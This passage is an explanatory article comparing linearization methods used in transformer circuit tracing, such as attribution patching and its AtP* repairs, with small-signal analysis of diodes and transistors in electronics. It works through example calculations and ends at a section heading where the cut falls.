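# Linearizing neural networks for circuit tracing, compared with small-signal analysis in electronics

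## Which parts of a transformer are nonlinear, and why do researchers want them linear?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Circuit tracing is finding out which of its internal parts produced a particular output, and through which connections. Most of the arithmetic inside a transformer is linear, meaning that the effects of separate inputs add and doubling an input doubles the result. A few operations are nonlinear, which makes tracing hard, so researchers replace them with linear operations that are valid for one prompt. Electrical engineers do much the same in small-signal analysis, where they replace a transistor with a linear model of its response to small changes around its working voltages and currents. Researchers have three main ways to linearize a network. They can estimate the effect of a change from gradients, hold the nonlinear factors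 at the values they took on the prompt, or train a sparse substitute network, called a transcoder, to replace whole layers.

### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "The Colosseum is in", a good model puts a high probability on "Rome". The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each later layer adds another vector to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream.

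Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer carries information from one token position to another. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. If r⁽ˡ⁾ is the residual stream after block l, a⁽ˡ⁾ the output of that block's attention layer and m⁽ˡ⁾ the output of its MLP, then

r⁽ˡ⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

After the last block, a matrix W_U multiplies the stream at the final position to produce the logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

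Because the layers only add to the residual stream, the logits are also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this sum with one term per component, equal to the component's output times the unembedding matrix W_U. (The formula leaves out the normalization that most models apply just before W_U.) A researcher can therefore calculate how much of the "Rome" logit came directly from a given MLP. This is less informative than it looks, because each term is itself a complicated function of everything earlier in the network. For example, an MLP may raise the "Rome" logit only because an earlier attention layer carried over the word "Colosseum".

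This basic plan has changed little. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, which covers models up to April 2026, Raschka finds that recent models such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are structurally similar to GPT-2 from 2019, with most changes inside individual components.

### Where attention is nonlinear

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream. For position i, a head computes a score for every position j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum of what it draws from those positions:

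sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

Here xᵢ is the vector that the head receives at position i, d is the size of the head's internal vectors, and the sums run over positions up to i. The second line is the softmax function again. The weights Aᵢⱼ, which form the attention pattern, are positive and add up to 1 for each i.

W_QK, the query-key (QK) matrix, determines which tokens a head attends to, and W_OV, the output-value (OV) matrix, determines what information it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues found a consequence of this separation in a model with a single attention layer. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK matrix makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV matrix then makes "mind" and "bay" more likely to come next. Nothing in the head links "in" to "mind" specifically, so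 it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Softmax makes the attention pattern nonlinear because the weights must sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and because they saturate. If a head has two positions to read from, both with score 0, each has weight 0.5. Raising the first score to 1 increases its weight to 0.73. If the first score had started at 4, its weight would have been 0.982, and raising the score to 5 would have increased the weight only to 0.993.

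An attention head would be nonlinear even without softmax. The score multiplies xᵢ by xⱼ, both of which come from the residual stream, and the pattern then multiplies xⱼ again, so the output would still be a cubic function of the stream. *Tracr* (2023), which describes a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights, calls softmax the only nonlinearity in a head, which leaves out these multiplications.

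The nonlinearity disappears if the attention pattern Aᵢⱼ is held constant. The third formula is then a weighted sum of the vectors xⱼ, each multiplied by the same matrix, so doubling xⱼ doubles its contribution. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which the model is run twice. The first run records every attention pattern. The second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. They showed this for attention-only models and set normalization aside.

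### Where normalization and the MLPs are nonlinear

Full-sized models have both. Before each attention layer and each MLP, most current models rescale the stream with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of the older LayerNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

The learned vector g scales each entry, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The division is the nonlinear step. If x is multiplied by ten, the denominator also grows tenfold, so the output doesn't change. This complicates tracing because components can change one another's influence without being directly connected. When one head adds a large vector to the stream, the denominator grows, which shrinks the other heads' contributions to the next layer's input. Ferrando and colleagues note that LayerNorm becomes linear,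 apart from an added constant, if its denominator is held constant.

The older type of MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix: MLP(x) = f(x W_in) W_out. The numbers that come out of f are the activations of the layer's neurons. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, lists the usual choices for f:

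ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). All three functions multiply z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. For ReLU, this factor jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, and for the other two it rises smoothly.

Shazeer's own proposal was to add a product. In a gated MLP, two matrices W and V act on the same input, one of the results passes through an activation function, and the layer multiplies the two entry by entry:

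MLP(x) = (SiLU(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂

This version, SwiGLU, had a prediction error (log-perplexity, where lower is better) of 1.636 in Shazeer's tests, compared with 1.677 for a ReLU layer of equal size. A variant with no activation function, xW ⊙ xV, reached 1.648, so the product alone accounted for most of the improvement. The product is also nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples the output. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

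Many recent models add a more abrupt nonlinearity, a router that selects which MLPs process each token. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sends each token through 8 of 256 MLPs chosen by the router, plus one that all tokens share. A small change in the residual stream can cause the router to replace one of the eight with another, which may make the output jump.

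### Circuits, and what linearity makes possible

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation on some task. Its nodes are individual units at particular token positions, and its edges are causal influences between them. One task in the paper was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost completely with every other neuron held at its average value.

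A graph whose nodes are neurons is hard to read because many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead uses features, which are sparsely active units that a second network learns to find and that often match a concept a person can name. Features are hard to define precisely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah leans towards "independent units" into which one can decompose the network's internal state, much as someone reverse-engineering a program has to divide its memory into variables.

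Whatever the nodes are, a graph with weighted edges makes the most sense if the connections are linear. Suppose a feature has activation 2 and connects with weight 0.5 to a second feature, which connects to the "Rome" logit with weight 3. If every step is linear, we can calculate the first feature's effect on the logit from the activation and weights alone, by multiplying along each path and adding the results. This path contributes 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, so if the feature's only other path contributes −1, its total effect is 2.

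The same multiplication works for whole layers. Take a model with two attention layers and one head in each, hold the attention patterns fixed, and write W₁ and W₂ for what each head does to the stream. Then the logits are

x(1 + W₁)(1 + W₂)W_U = xW_U + xW₁W_U + xW₂W_U + xW₁W₂W_U

Each term on the right represents a route from input to output: past both heads, through only the first, through only the second, or through both in turn. Linearity also lets researchers break down each node's input exactly. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the edges into a feature add up to the input of its activation function, and they value the linear setup because it makes attribution "a well-defined, principled operation".

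When a function multiplies two inputs, a change in its output can't be divided uniquely between them. For example, if f = xy and the inputs go from x = 1, y = 1 to x = 3, y = 2, the output rises by 5, from 1 to 6. The share due to x depends on which input is changed first.

- Changing x alone from the starting point adds 2, and changing y alone adds 1. Together that makes 3, which is too little.
- Undoing x alone from the end point removes 4, and undoing y alone removes 3. Together that makes 7, which is too much.
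- Changing x first and then y gives 2 and 3. Changing y first and then x gives 1 and 4. Both pairs add up to 5, and they disagree about x.

For a product f = xy, changing the inputs by Δx and Δy changes the output by Δf = yΔx + xΔy + ΔxΔy, where x and y are the starting values. The last term depends on both inputs jointly, and nothing about the function determines how to divide it between them, so the analyst has to adopt a convention. Arora and colleagues use the half rule for the products in gated MLPs. At x = 3 and y = 2, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 6 for x and 6 for y, a total of 12 for an output of 6. The half rule halves both shares so that they add up to the output. The even split is still the analyst's choice, and a different rule would produce a different circuit from the same network.

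### Activation patching and its price

Researchers can also intervene on the network without linearizing it. Activation patching overwrites an internal activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that MLP is involved in identifying the landmark or recalling its city. Patching components that register only that the text is English, or that it is about a location, has little effect because both prompts share those features.

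Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of patching component n as

I(n) = L(M(x_clean | n ← n(x_noise))) − L(M(x_clean))

M is the model, x_clean is the prompt under study, x_noise is the other prompt, and L is a number that summarizes the model's behaviour. Here L could be the logit difference, which is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris".

Since everything after the patch runs as usual, the measurement contains no approximation. But it tests one component at a time, so the product xy is still a problem. When x and y can only be 0 or 1, xy is an AND gate. If both are 0 in the original prompt, patching in a 1 for either one leaves the output at 0, but if both are 1, patching in a 0 for either one changes the output to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the results are reversed for an OR gate, so a researcher who patches in only one direction will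 miss parts of one kind of circuit or the other. Real networks contain something like OR gates. In some, a backup head takes over when researchers disable the main one. In one case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the main head appeared to have less than a third of its real effect.

Patching components in pairs would expose such interactions, but it would take too many runs to be practical. Even patching one component at a time takes a lot of compute, because each patch needs its own run of the model. By the dimensions given in Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Patching all pairs would take about 7 billion. For single neurons in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion places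 to patch on a 1,024-token prompt. All the runs must be repeated for each new pair of prompts.

A linear approximation of the model avoids most of this computation, since gradients can then estimate the effect of every patch at once. Nanda justifies the approximation by arguing that a patch between two similar prompts is a small, local change. The product xy shows why both properties matter. Near x = 1, y = 1, its best linear approximation weights changes in x and y equally, while near x = 3, y = 2, it gives changes in x a weight of 2 and changes in y a weight of 3. The error from either point is ΔxΔy, which is 0.01 when both inputs change by 0.1, but 2 when they change by 2 and 1. Ameisen and colleagues compare their linearized model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. For any linear approximation of a network, researchers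 therefore need to know which state it is linear around and how large a change it can still predict.

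## How does small-signal analysis treat a nonlinear electronic circuit?

Engineers who design amplifiers deal with both questions in a fixed order. They find the state first, build a linear model around it, and then check that the changes stay within the model's range. The state is the circuit's operating point, meaning the voltages and currents in it when only the constant supplies are on. Engineers call the linear model around it the small-signal model. WPI's *Incremental (Small Signal) Analysis*, a course handout from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, gives four steps:

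1. Find the operating point of every component from the full nonlinear equations.
2. Redraw the circuit, putting a linear element in place of each nonlinear component. Its value comes from the derivative of the component's equation at the operating point. Resistors stay as they are, and constant sources drop out because they don't change.
3. Solve the linear circuit for the changes.
4. Add the changes to the operating point to get the total voltages and currents.

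According to the handout, the answer is invalid if the changes turn out not to be small, and how small they must be depends on the accuracy required. A circuit with one diode can show how this works.

### Solving for the operating point

A diode conducts easily in one direction only. Its current I rises exponentially with the voltage V across it:

I = I_S (exp(V / V_T) − 1)

I_S is the saturation current, the tiny current that leaks through when the voltage is reversed. V_T is the thermal voltage, proportional to temperature. *The Diode* (Leach, 2010) gives it as 25.85 mV at 300 kelvin and multiplies it by a factor that is about 1 for diodes on a chip. We take that factor as 1 and I_S as 10⁻¹⁴ A.

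Now connect the diode to a 5 V supply through a 4,345-ohm resistor. The same current flows through both, so

(5 − V) / 4345 = 10⁻¹⁴ (exp(V / 0.02585) − 1)

V appears both inside and outside the exponential, so ordinary algebra can't isolate it. Engineers instead guess a value and refine it. If V were 0.7 V, the resistor would carry 0.990 mA, but the diode needs only 0.6545 V to carry that much. At 0.6545 V, the resistor would carry 1.000 mA, for which the diode needs 0.6547 V. Further rounds change almost nothing, so the operating point is about 0.655 V and 1 mA.

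So far, the only approximation is rounding. Finding the operating point is necessary because the derivative depends on where it is taken. At 0 V, this diode's derivative corresponds to a resistance of 2.6 trillion ohms, so a model built there would show practically no connection. Analyzing a circuit without first finding its operating point is "the equivalent of testing it with the power off", according to GNU's *AC command*, a page in a circuit simulator's manual.

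### Replacing the diode with a resistor

The derivative of the diode equation is

dI/dV = (I + I_S) / V_T ≈ I / V_T

The inverse of the diode's small-signal conductance is a resistance, V_T / I. For small changes around 1 mA, the diode therefore behaves like a 25.85-ohm resistor.

Suppose the supply rises by 100 mV. The small-signal circuit omits the constant 5 V and has a 100 mV source driving the 4,345-ohm resistor in series with the diode's 25.85-ohm resistance. The diode's share of the change is 25.85 / (4345 + 25.85), or 0.59 percent, which is 0.591 mV. Solving the full equation again for 5.1 V gives a change of 0.585 mV, so the linear model is about 1 percent too high.

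Linearization saves little work in a circuit with one diode. With many transistors, however, an exact formula for the output becomes too long to be useful. *Small-signal equivalent circuits*, a University of Twente textbook chapter that makes this point, therefore recommends linearizing each component before analysing the circuit, rather than deriving the exact formula and linearizing that. Both approaches give the same first-order result, by the chain rule, but linearizing the components first lets the analysis use every method for linear circuits. Simulators automate this sequence. PSpice computes the operating point, takes the partial derivatives of each nonlinear device there, and uses them to run a linear analysis, according to Cadence's *PSpice User Guide* (2019).

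### Two slopes at one point

The diode also has a static resistance, which is its voltage divided by its current. At the operating point this is 0.655 V / 1 mA, or 655 ohms, about 25 times the differential resistance of 26 ohms that the derivative gives. On a graph of current against voltage, the static resistance is the inverse of the slope of the straight line from the origin to the operating point, and the differential resistance is the inverse of the slope of the tangent at that point. For an ordinary resistor, the two lines coincide, so the two resistances are equal.

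The line through the origin gives the right total, 1 mA at 0.655 V, but the wrong response to a change. If we use its resistance of 655 ohms in the calculation above, the 100 mV rise in the supply raises the diode's voltage by 13.1 mV, 22 times the true figure. Sarun's *Diode Resistance* tabulates measured values for a diode whose current rises from 20 to 30 mA as its voltage goes from 0.78 to 0.80 V. Its differential resistance is therefore 2 ohms, while its static resistance in the same range is about 32 ohms. In a neural network, freezing a gate corresponds to using the line through the origin, and taking a gradient corresponds to using the tangent.

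The tangent can also give the total current, but only if its equation includes a constant. In the example, the tangent meets the voltage axis at 0.629 V, so its equation is I = (V − 0.629) / 25.85. The Twente chapter distinguishes the "linear equivalent circuit", which keeps the constants as fixed sources and reproduces the operating point, from the small-signal circuit, which omits them and describes only changes.

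For large swings, Sarun defines a third resistance, calculated from the straight line between the two ends of the swing. If the diode's voltage rises by 60 mV from the operating point, its current rises by 9.2 mA, so this average resistance is 6.5 ohms. It describes that change exactly, but calculating it requires knowing the current at the far end of the swing.

### How small is small?

Let v be a change in the diode's voltage and i the resulting change in its current. Since I_S is negligible here, the relative change in current is

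i / I = exp(v / V_T) − 1 = v / V_T + ½ (v / V_T)² + …

In *The Diode Small Signal Model*, Leuschen (2024) writes out this series and keeps only the first term, provided that v is much smaller than V_T. The table compares the predictions with the exact value. A relative change of 0.21 means the current rises by 21 percent.

| Change in voltage | True relative change in current | Linear forecast | Forecast with the squared term |
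|---|---|---|---|
| +5 mV | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| +10 mV | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| +60 mV | 9.2 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| −60 mV | −0.90 | −2.3 | 0.37 |

The linear forecast is 9 percent too low at 5 mV and 18 percent too low at 10 mV. At 60 mV it gives only a quarter of the true change, even though 60 mV is less than a tenth of the diode's 655 mV. The last row is worse, because a fall of 230 percent would mean 1.3 mA flowing backwards through a diode that can leak only 10⁻¹⁴ A in that direction. Adding the squared term doesn't help there, since the forecast then shows current rising when the voltage has fallen.

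The squared term is more useful as a warning. For any smooth function f, a change of v from the operating point V gives

f(V + v) = f(V) + f′(V) v + ½ f″(V) v² + …

The squared term divided by the linear one is f″v / 2f′, so the linear model is accurate only when |v| is much smaller than 2|f′ / f″|. This limit depends on how fast the slope changes relative to the slope itself. For the diode, f′ / f″ is V_T, so v must be well below 2V_T, or 52 mV. The squared term stays under 10 percent of the linear one for changes up to about 5 mV, and under 1 percent for changes up to about 0.5 mV.

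Other components stay approximately linear for larger signals. In a MOSFET, the type of transistor in most chips, the current is proportional to the square of the overdrive, the amount by which the control voltage exceeds a threshold. The signal must be much smaller than twice the overdrive for the linear approximation to hold (IIT Madras lecture, 2006). With an overdrive of 0.5 V, a 50 mV signal makes the squared term 5 percent of the linear one, compared with 97 percent for the same signal across the diode.

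If the input is a pure tone with amplitude v_p, the squared term produces a second tone at twice the frequency. In the MOSFET, this tone's amplitude relative to the original is v_p divided by four times the overdrive, or 2.5 percent in the example. Squaring also adds a constant, so a strong signal shifts the average current.

Curvature also makes signals interact, whereas in a linear circuit their effects simply add (superposition). In the diode, a 5 mV signal raises the current by 21.3 percent. Two such signals in series raise it by 47.2 percent, compared with the 42.7 percent that adding their separate effects would give. The difference of about 4.6 percentage points is the product of the two separate increases, 0.213 × 0.213, a joint term like the ΔxΔy in the product of two network activations.

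### Transistors and transconductance

A transistor has three terminals, and the voltage between two of them controls a current through the third. In a bipolar transistor, the collector current I_C depends exponentially on the voltage between the base and the emitter, much like the current in a diode. Chew and Chen (2017) linearize it in the same way and obtain

g_m = I_C / V_T

The transconductance is the change in output current per unit change in input voltage. At a bias current of 1 mA, it is 38.7 mA per volt. The transistor's small-signal model is therefore mainly a current source controlled by the input voltage, whereas the diode's is a resistor.

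A resistor R_C between the collector and the supply turns the change in current into a change in voltage, with a gain of −g_m R_C. With a collector current of 1 mA, a 5 V supply and a 2,500-ohm resistor, the output is 2.5 V and the gain is −97. A 1 mV rise at the input therefore lowers the output by 97 mV.

In a fuller transistor model, the base and collector currents each depend on two voltages, which gives four partial derivatives. The Twente chapter represents these with two resistors and two controlled sources. For most purposes, it keeps only one resistor, the input resistance, and one controlled source, whose gain is the transconductance.

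### When the operating point moves

All these values hold only at one operating point. Raising the diode's voltage by just 18 mV doubles its current and halves its differential resistance. After the 60 mV rise in the table, the current is 10.2 mA and the resistance is 2.5 ohms. An engineer who kept using 26 ohms there would be wrong by a factor of ten, even for tiny changes. The model keeps the same form, but the engineer has to repeat step 1 and put the new current into the formulas.

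Some circuits exploit this dependence. Leach describes an attenuator in which a constant control current sets the resistance of four diodes, which determines how much of a signal gets through. With the same components, including 10,000-ohm resistors, the circuit passes 1/21 of the signal at a control current of 0.1 mA and 1/201 at 1 mA.

Designers can also choose an operating point that makes the linear model accurate. Agarwal and Lang (2007), in *Incremental Analysis*, describe sending music over a light beam with an LED, whose current rises exponentially with voltage. Driving the LED with the music signal alone distorts the sound. Adding a constant voltage and keeping the signal small enough that the curve is nearly straight over its range leaves the sound almost undistorted. For a MOSFET amplifier, Agarwal and Lang (2007), in *Amplifiers*, recommend an operating point in the middle of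 the valid input range, which leaves the most room for the signal to swing in both directions. Choosing a larger overdrive widens the range in which the model holds, but at a fixed current it reduces the transconductance and therefore the gain.

### Switches, clipping and mixers

Engineers use large-signal analysis for circuits that depend on changes no single tangent can describe. It solves the nonlinear equations over the whole range of the signal. In PSpice, this means calculating the circuit's behaviour over time, which Cadence notes takes much more computing time than the linear analysis.

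A NAND gate gives a low output only when both inputs are high. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that with the inputs fixed, the gate reduces to a linear network of resistors and a voltage source. That network doesn't describe what happens when a switch flips. If both inputs are high and one is turned off, the output goes from low to high. A small-signal model predicts no effect, because with both inputs firmly high, a slight change in either does practically nothing to the output.

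Clipping occurs when an amplifier's output reaches the limits of its supply. If the input of the transistor amplifier above drops by 60 mV, the linear model predicts an output of 8.3 V, even though the supply is only 5 V. The real output rises to about 4.75 V and can barely rise further. A linear model built at that new point has a gain of only about −9.5, so it underestimates how far the output falls when the input recovers.

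A mixer multiplies two signals to shift one of them to another frequency, as radios do. The product of a 90 MHz tone and an 89.8 MHz tone contains tones at 0.2 and 179.8 MHz, neither of which was in the input. A linear circuit with constant coefficients can't create new frequencies. Cadence gives an example in which both inputs, x and y, have an operating point of 0 V. The derivatives of xy with respect to x and y are y and x, which are both zero at that point, so the small-signal model gives an output of zero. The mixer's whole output is in the joint term ΔxΔy, which the small-signal model omits.

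Small-signal analysis can still handle a mixer if the operating point can vary. In *Simulation Methods for RF Integrated Circuits*, Kundert treats the strong, regular tone that drives the mixer as part of the circuit, and only the weak incoming signal as an input. A large-signal calculation finds the repeating pattern of the circuit's voltages and currents over one cycle of the strong tone. Linearizing around that cycle gives a model that is linear in the weak signal but has coefficients that vary over the cycle, which lets it shift frequencies.

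## What does attribution patching estimate, and what does it miss?

Attribution patching is the circuit-tracing method closest to small-signal analysis. It estimates the result of activation patching from tangent slopes at one operating point, in this case the activations on one prompt. Engineers can limit a signal to a few millivolts, but a patch swaps in the full value of an activation from another prompt, however different that value is.

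### Change times gradient

Take one component, such as an attention head at one token position. Let a be its activation on the prompt under study and a + δ its activation on the other prompt. Let F(a) be the output measure as a function of that activation alone, with the input fixed and all later layers recomputed. Activation patching measures F(a + δ) − F(a), and a Taylor expansion gives

F(a + δ) − F(a) = ∇F(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

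The gradient ∇F(a) lists the tangent slope of F for each entry of a. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

I(n) ≈ ∇F(a) · δ

Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the Colosseum prompt and (1, 3) on the Louvre prompt. If the gradient of the logit difference is (0.4, −0.1), the estimated change is 0.4 × (−1) + (−0.1) × 2 = −0.6, so the patch should lower the "Rome" logit by 0.6 relative to the "Paris" logit.

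One forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every component, and a single backward pass gives all the gradients. The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output, so by the time it reaches the first layer it has calculated the derivative with respect to every activation. Each score then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, compared with the 120,000 needed to patch GPT-2 XL's heads one by one.

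Linearity also makes scores add within a layer, so an MLP's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers don't add, because the effect of a head in layer 7 includes whatever passes through layer 8. Each score describes a change in one component while the others start from their original values, so no score includes the joint term ΔxΔy.

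### From components to edges

A component's score doesn't show which later components pass its effect on. For that, researchers score edges, where the edge from u to v is the contribution that u's output makes to v's input. The input to v is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so a researcher can change u's contribution to v without changing what u sends anywhere else. Nanda proposed the estimate

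I(u → v) ≈ δᵤ · ∇ᵥF

Here δᵤ is the change in u's output, and ∇ᵥF is the gradient with respect to v's input. The first factor depends only on u and the second only on v, so the same three passes supply both for every edge, and each edge then requires only one more multiplication of two vectors. This saving matters because even a small model has many edges. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 in GPT-2 Small, even when they treat each MLP as a single node.

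Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used these scores to find circuits. Their method, edge attribution patching, scores every edge and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. They compared it with ACDC, an older algorithm that patches edges one by one, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuit better on two of the three.

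Accurate estimates can't explain that success. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of real patches on one task, in which a small attention-only model completes a Python function's documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice the true effects. For the edges with the worst estimates, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value, so the initial slope overestimated the total change.

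A ranking can still be useful despite errors like these, since an important edge still looks important when its score is doubled. Researchers can also catch overestimates by actually patching the top candidates. An important component with a score near zero is a worse problem, because it never reaches the list of candidates.

### The first test, on GPT-2 Small

Nanda's original comparison is now mostly of historical interest, but it revealed a limit that later work has had to address. It used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, on the indirect object identification task. One prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the other prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The output measure was the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit.

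The estimates agreed well with real patches for the outputs of individual heads and of nearly all layers. They also agreed for a head's query and key vectors, which it multiplies to get attention scores, and for its value vectors, which it copies from one position to another. They recovered the broad outline of the circuit that other researchers had found by hand. They agreed poorly for the residual stream as a whole and for the first MLP.

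Normalization explains much of the failure on the residual stream. Dividing a vector by its length removes any change along the vector's own direction, so the gradient assigns no effect to such changes. Suppose the stream is (1, 0) and a patch changes it to (0, 1). Both vectors have length 1, so normalization leaves them unchanged. The gradient at (1, 0) captures the second entry's rise of 1 but misses the first entry's fall of 1. If the output measure is the second entry minus the first, the true change is 2 and the estimate is 1. Nanda expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly on the stream near the last layer, because so little computation remains after it, but found that normalization made the estimates inaccurate.

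A patch to one head is usually small relative to the residual stream and nearly at right angles to it, so the problem hardly arises there. For large patches, Nanda suggested treating the normalization denominator as a constant. Kramár and colleagues found that, in a toy model consisting only of normalization, this generally helped when the old and new vectors were more than 60 degrees apart but often made estimates for small patches less accurate.

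Nanda's explanation for the first MLP is more speculative. In GPT-2 Small, this layer seems to work largely as an extension of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. The vocabulary's roughly 50,000 tokens are separate points, and training has not required the model to behave smoothly between those for "John" and "Mary".

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and found two ways in which it misses important components. One involves attention. With only two positions to read from, a head's weight on the first depends on the gap g between their scores:

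A = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), with slope A(1 − A)

Suppose the gap is 7 on the prompt under study, so the weight is 0.9991. A patch to the query changes the gap to −3, which lowers the weight to 0.047, a change of −0.95. The slope at the operating point is only 0.00091, and multiplying it by the change of −10 in the gap gives an estimate of −0.009, about a hundredth of the real effect. The head therefore gets a score near zero even though the patch moves most of its attention from one token to the other.

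Patching in the opposite direction gives a different estimate. At a gap of −3 the slope is 0.045, so the estimate for a change of +10 is +0.45, about half the true +0.95. Researchers have chosen different directions, with Nanda taking gradients on the corrupted prompt and Kramár and colleagues taking them on the clean one. A weight can also saturate near zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α), or about 7 for a weight of 0.0009.

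Kramár and colleagues' repair is to calculate the softmax exactly and linearize only what comes after it. For queries, they take the query vectors from one prompt and the keys from the other, compute the new attention weights, and multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights:

I(query) ≈ (A_patched − A_clean) · ∂L/∂A

In the example, suppose the logit difference rises by 2 for each unit of weight that moves from the second token to the first. The ordinary estimate for the patch is −0.018, and the repaired estimate is −1.9. A similar formula works for keys. For all queries and keys, the repair takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

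On a prompt pair that asks for the country of Barcelona or Beijing, many of the components that attribution patching missed in Pythia-12B were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. The repair accounted for most of the improvement on this pair. The paper ranks components but doesn't test how close the estimated effects are to the true ones.

### Paths that cancel

Attribution patching can also miss a component that acts through two paths with opposite effects. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 1.00 through its direct connection to the output and lowers it by 0.95 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.05. The table shows what happens if attribution patching estimates the direct effect perfectly but slightly overestimates the size of the indirect effect.

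| Error in the indirect effect | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −0.950 | 0.050 |
| 5 percent | 1.00 | −0.998 | 0.0025 |
| 10 percent | 1.00 | −1.045 | −0.045 |

A 5 percent error on one path shrinks the total to a twentieth of its true value, and a 10 percent error reverses its sign. Kramár and colleagues rank components by absolute value, so their concern is shrinkage. A researcher who wants to know whether the neuron helps or hurts "Rome" would also have to worry about the sign.

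Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose a model has 12 layers and the indirect path runs through only one of them. Zeroing the gradient through that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Zeroing it through the neuron's own layer gives 0, and zeroing it through any of the other ten gives the faulty 0.0025. GradDrop divides the sum by 11, because the neuron's own layer contributes nothing, and gets 0.093. This is nearly twice the true effect, but it is large enough that the neuron no longer looks irrelevant.

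The evidence that cancellation causes real misses is weaker than the evidence for saturation. Of three neurons that GradDrop recovered in Pythia-12B, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict, but the third had no direct effect. Cancellation also depends on the exact prompts, so averaging over many prompts reduces the problem. For a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend using both repairs together, which they call AtP\*. For many pairs, they recommend only the attention repair for heads, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

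### How large could a missed component be?

Neither repair guarantees that no important component is missed. Patching every remaining component individually would show whether any were, but it would require the many model runs that gradients were meant to avoid. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random subsets. They include each component in a subset with a small probability, and run the model once per subset with all its members patched. They then estimate the effect of each component outside the top of the AtP\* ranking by subtracting the average effect of the subsets that don't contain it from the average effect of those that do.

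They then look for the smallest threshold θ at which a statistical test rules out that any of these components has an effect of θ or more. This lets them say, for example, with 99 percent confidence that no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than θ. The test limits the size of each missed effect but not the number of missed components, so a thousand small effects could still add up to something important.

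The method assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for a component is off by its total interaction with all the others, multiplied by the probability of including a component in a subset, so a low probability keeps the error small. In one test, the bound fell fairly quickly to the largest effect among the components that AtP\* had actually missed.

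### Averaging the gradient along the way

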